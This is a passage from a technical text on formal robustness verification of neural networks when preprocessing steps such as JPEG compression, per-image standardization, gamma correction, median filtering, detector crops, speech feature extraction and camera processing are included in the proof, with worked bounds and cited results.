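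Suppose every entry in the quantization table is 10, so rounding changes each coefficient by at most 5. If all 64 errors in a block add up at one pixel, its value changes by about 35 intensity levels, so a sound pixel box must allow an error of about 35 at every pixel. But the cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so the root-mean-square error over the block cannot exceed 5, a seventh of what the box allows. A zonotope with one noise symbol per coefficient preserves the dependence between pixel errors, but it needs 64 symbols per block.

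The problem is smaller for a uniform brightness shift, which changes only one of the 64 coefficients in each block, the one for the average. A shift of one camera step changes this coefficient by 8, so shifts of up to 25 steps in either direction cover a range of 400. With a table entry of 10, the rounded coefficient jumps 40 times over that range. A 224 by 224 image has 784 blocks, so there are at most about 31,400 different compressed images, and a computer can test them all. This count assumes that nothing clips or rounds the image before compression.

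For a system that receives JPEG files, the simplest remedy is to use the stored coefficients as the raw input. The lossy rounding has already happened, so only the decoding has to go into the composed graph. *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023) trains classifiers on the coefficients themselves, which also removes the inverse transform from the system. However, a property of the stored coefficients does not cover changes to the scene before compression.

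Replacing the rounding with a smooth function is not sound unless the proof also bounds the difference between the two, as it would have to for the imitated blur in the wildfire detector. Near a rounding boundary, that difference can reach half a table entry. The watermarking paper uses a smooth function only for training, which requires useful gradients, and uses standard JPEG for evaluation.

### Standardizing each image by its own statistics

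Normalization with fixed statistics is affine, but some systems standardize each image by its own mean m and standard deviation s:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / s

Both m and s depend on all the pixels, including xᵢ. A two-pixel image shows how much precision an encoding can lose as a result. If x₁ is brighter than x₂, then m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and s = (x₁ − x₂)/2, so the standardized image is always (1, −1).

Let x₁ range from 0.6 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows what interval arithmetic returns for the first pixel.

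| Method | x₁ − m | s | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 4 |
| Simplifying x₁ − m to (x₁ − x₂)/2 first | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.33 to 3 |
| True range | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 |

The middle row is calculated as if the numerator and the divisor were independent, although they are the same number. If the ranges of the two pixels overlap, s can reach zero and no finite bound exists. Software often adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid this, but the function is still very steep near s = 0.

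Larger images are less extreme because pixel noise can change their standard deviation by at most the size of the noise. For a photograph with s = 0.2 and a pixel 0.5 above the mean, noise of two camera steps puts the divisor between 0.192 and 0.208, and interval arithmetic puts the standardized pixel between 2.33 and 2.68. With fixed statistics, the range would be 2.46 to 2.54. The bounds are more than four times as wide, but still finite and possibly useful.

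A verifier can tighten the bounds on per-image standardization by treating the image's mean m and standard deviation s as two extra inputs and splitting their ranges. The step is affine once both are fixed. Retraining the network with the same mean and standard deviation for every image removes the problem.

Retraining without per-image standardization has a drawback, though, because standardization cancels uniform changes in lighting. If every pixel x becomes αx + β with α > 0, the mean m becomes αm + β and the standard deviation s becomes αs, so the standardized image does not change. One run of the network then covers every contrast factor and brightness shift, as long as no pixel is clipped or rounded and the software adds no constant to the divisor. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation, so the formula must be simplified before verification.

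### Gamma correction

If the exponent r in gamma correction is known and only the pixel value x varies, two straight lines can enclose the curve xʳ. For r = 0.5 and x between 0.25 and 0.36, the line through the endpoints is at most 0.0023 below the curve, or about half of one 8-bit pixel level.

Black pixels cause more trouble because, when r is below 1, the slope of xʳ becomes infinite at 0, so no Lipschitz constant exists. With r = 0.5, raising a black pixel by one camera step raises the result by 16 steps. A verifier has to allow for this amplified noise in every dark area.

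If both x and r vary, the exact range for one pixel is still easy to find, because the extremes lie at the ends of the ranges. For pixels from 0.45 to 0.55 and r from 0.8 to 1.25, the result lies between 0.37 and 0.62. But bounding each pixel separately loses the information that all pixels share the same r. Fixing the photograph and varying only r avoids most of this loss.

As with contrast, an exhaustive check is possible if the software rounds to 8 bits, because the rounded outputs for the 256 possible pixel values change at most about 22,000 times in total as r goes from 0.5 to 2.

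Randomized smoothing can give a statistical certificate of robustness to gamma correction. Applying gamma correction with exponent r₁ and then r₂ is the same as applying it once with exponent r₁r₂, so the parameters multiply instead of adding. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, adapt the random noise to this rule. They found that asymmetric Rayleigh noise gives better certificates than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise for some parameter values, and they believe theirs is the first certificate for gamma correction. As with brightness, the rule fails if the software rounds between the two corrections.

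Verifying the preprocessing code directly is not yet a good alternative. Gamma correction usually calls a power function from the language's mathematics library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* found that software verifiers do not fully support C's mathematics library, and that supplying explicit code for the missing functions led to no visible improvement.

### Median filters and histogram equalization

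A median filter removes isolated noisy pixels by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This looks like a sorting problem, but minimum and maximum operations express it exactly. For three pixels,

median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))

Each comparison of two pixel values a and b takes one ReLU. If t = ReLU(a − b), the maximum is b + t and the minimum is a − t. Finding the median of three pixels takes three ReLUs, and finding the median of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood takes 19. Filtering a 224 by 224 colour image therefore takes about 2.9 million ReLUs before the network's first layer.

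Many of the comparisons cause no extra work. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 120 and 200 and the noise is at most 5, their order is fixed, so each comparison has only one possible result. Flat areas such as sky are harder because tiny changes reorder the pixels.

The exact interval bounds on a single median output are the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits, which take little compute. The verifier obtains these bounds only if it has rules for the minimum and maximum themselves. If they are written with ReLUs instead, interval arithmetic bounds the maximum of two pixels between 0 and 1 as 0 to 2, rather than 0 to 1.

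Pei and colleagues verify a different property of median filters. They keep the photograph fixed and vary the size of the neighbourhood, which gives at most 298 versions of a 299 by 299 image.

Histogram equalization increases contrast by spreading the pixel values over the whole range. A pixel's new value is the share of pixels that are no brighter than it. An exact formula compares every pixel with every other one, and the result of each comparison jumps from 0 to 1. A 224 by 224 grayscale image needs about 2.5 billion comparisons.

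Sound limits take much less computation. If every pixel can change by up to ε, a pixel with original value c can rank at or above at most the pixels with original values up to c + 2ε, and at least those with values up to c − 2ε. The verifier can read both shares of pixels from the original histogram. These limits can be wide because equalization itself amplifies noise. In a foggy photograph where each gray level near 128 contains 10% of the pixels, noise of one gray level can move a pixel's output by 51 levels in either direction. The limits also ignore dependencies between pixels, so the resulting box contains many images that equalization never produces.

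Equalization depends only on the order of the pixel values. Uniform changes in brightness, contrast or gamma preserve this order, so they leave the equalized image unchanged unless clipping or rounding merges two gray levels.

### Crops chosen by a detector

When a detector chooses the region that the classifier receives, a small change in the image can move the crop's edges by a whole pixel. A graph that includes this step must contain the detector, a selection rule and a resize with variable weights. Few verifiers support this combination.

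Verifying the two networks separately avoids most of these operators:

1. Prove that for every allowed raw image, the detector selects the same object and each edge of its box moves by at most, say, two pixels.
2. For each possible crop, verify the classifier on all the allowed raw images.

Each of the four edges then has five possible positions, which gives 625 crops. Every crop has its own constant resize matrix, so the queries in the second step need no new operators. The proof is sound but slightly stronger than necessary, because it pairs every raw image with every crop, including crops the detector would not choose for that image.

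The detector is likely to be the harder part to verify. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and keep those with the highest scores. If two traffic signs have almost equal scores, a little noise can make the software switch from one to the other. The verifier then has to consider crops around both signs, and the classifier may correctly give them different labels.

### Speech features as a long nonlinear chain

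Speech recognition systems usually convert a recording into a table of loudness values per frequency band before it reaches the network. This conversion combines several of the difficulties above. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, included it in their verifier, PROVER, by arranging the calculation into four stages:

1. **A matrix multiplication.** It subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, fades the ends of each short frame and applies the Fourier transform. The transform uses complex numbers, so the researchers compute the real and imaginary parts with separate real matrices.
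2. **Squaring.** This turns each part into a measure of energy.
3. **Another matrix multiplication.** It adds the two squares for each frequency and groups the frequencies into bands that imitate human hearing.
4. **A logarithm of each band.**

The matrix multiplications are exact in DeepPoly, the method on which PROVER builds. Only the squares and logarithms need linear relaxations.

When x ranges from l to u, the usual upper bound on x² is the line joining the curve's endpoints, and the usual lower bound is the line touching the curve at the midpoint. But the lower line can go negative, and the logarithm that follows is undefined for negative numbers. If x ranges from 1 to 5, the lower line is 6x − 9, which equals −3 at x = 1. Ryou and colleagues therefore choose a line that touches the curve elsewhere and stays positive, which here is approximately 4x − 4. This line is looser at the upper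 end, where it gives about 16 and the true value is 25.

For the logarithm, the lower bound is the line joining the curve's endpoints, and the upper bound is a line touching the curve in the middle. The text describes the two lines as parallel, which would make the upper bound unsound, but the printed formula correctly uses the tangent.

The researchers tested a network with 83.6% overall accuracy on the first 100 recordings of spoken digits that it classified correctly. They measured noise in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so −80 dB means changes of up to one ten-thousandth of that sample's amplitude. The table gives the share of recordings certified by the simpler of PROVER's two versions.

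| Noise | Linear bounds for squares and logarithms | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Both columns used the same network and verification, so the difference comes from the preprocessing alone. It shows the benefit of keeping the frequencies connected to the original samples, but not how much precision the linear bounds lose, because there is no exact result for comparison.

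A second version of PROVER searches for better bounds inside the recurrent network. At −70 dB, it certified twice as many recordings as the simpler version. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, it certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

These noise levels are extremely low. The common 16-bit audio format divides the range from silence to the loudest possible sample into 32,768 steps. Even for a recording at full volume, −90 dB is about one step and −100 dB is about a third of a step. If a system receives 16-bit samples directly, a set with a radius of a third of a step contains only the original recording. The result for 35 words therefore shows that the method works through the whole chain, but it guarantees little about real background noise.

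### Undisclosed processing inside the camera

Cameras process the sensor's measurements before any application receives them. Most sensors record only one colour per pixel, so the camera must estimate the other two. It may also remove noise, sharpen edges and adjust different parts of the image separately. Many of these operations resemble steps that a verifier can bound. For example, sharpening can be a convolution, and noise removal can use a median filter.

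Manufacturers often keep their cameras' image-processing algorithms secret, and without a formula, nobody can derive an abstract transformer. Testing the camera cannot replace the formula, because two functions can agree on every tested image and still differ on others. JPEG discards information, but it is easier in this respect because the standard is public and each file contains its quantization tables.

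An engineer can still define the camera's output as the raw input. The proof then covers every step in the application's own software, but a brightness range applies to the delivered pixels, not the light in the scene. If the light doubles, the camera may shorten its exposure and deliver almost the same image, or it may brighten the shadows and leave the rest unchanged.

Verifying a property of the light entering the camera requires knowing how the camera processes it. Some cameras can deliver unprocessed sensor data, which lets developers run their own conversion and include it in the composed graph. Otherwise the manufacturer has to disclose the function, as in the wildfire case study, where the researchers received the formula for the blur but still had to approximate it. A firmware update can change the processing, so the proof would also have to specify the firmware version it applies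 to.
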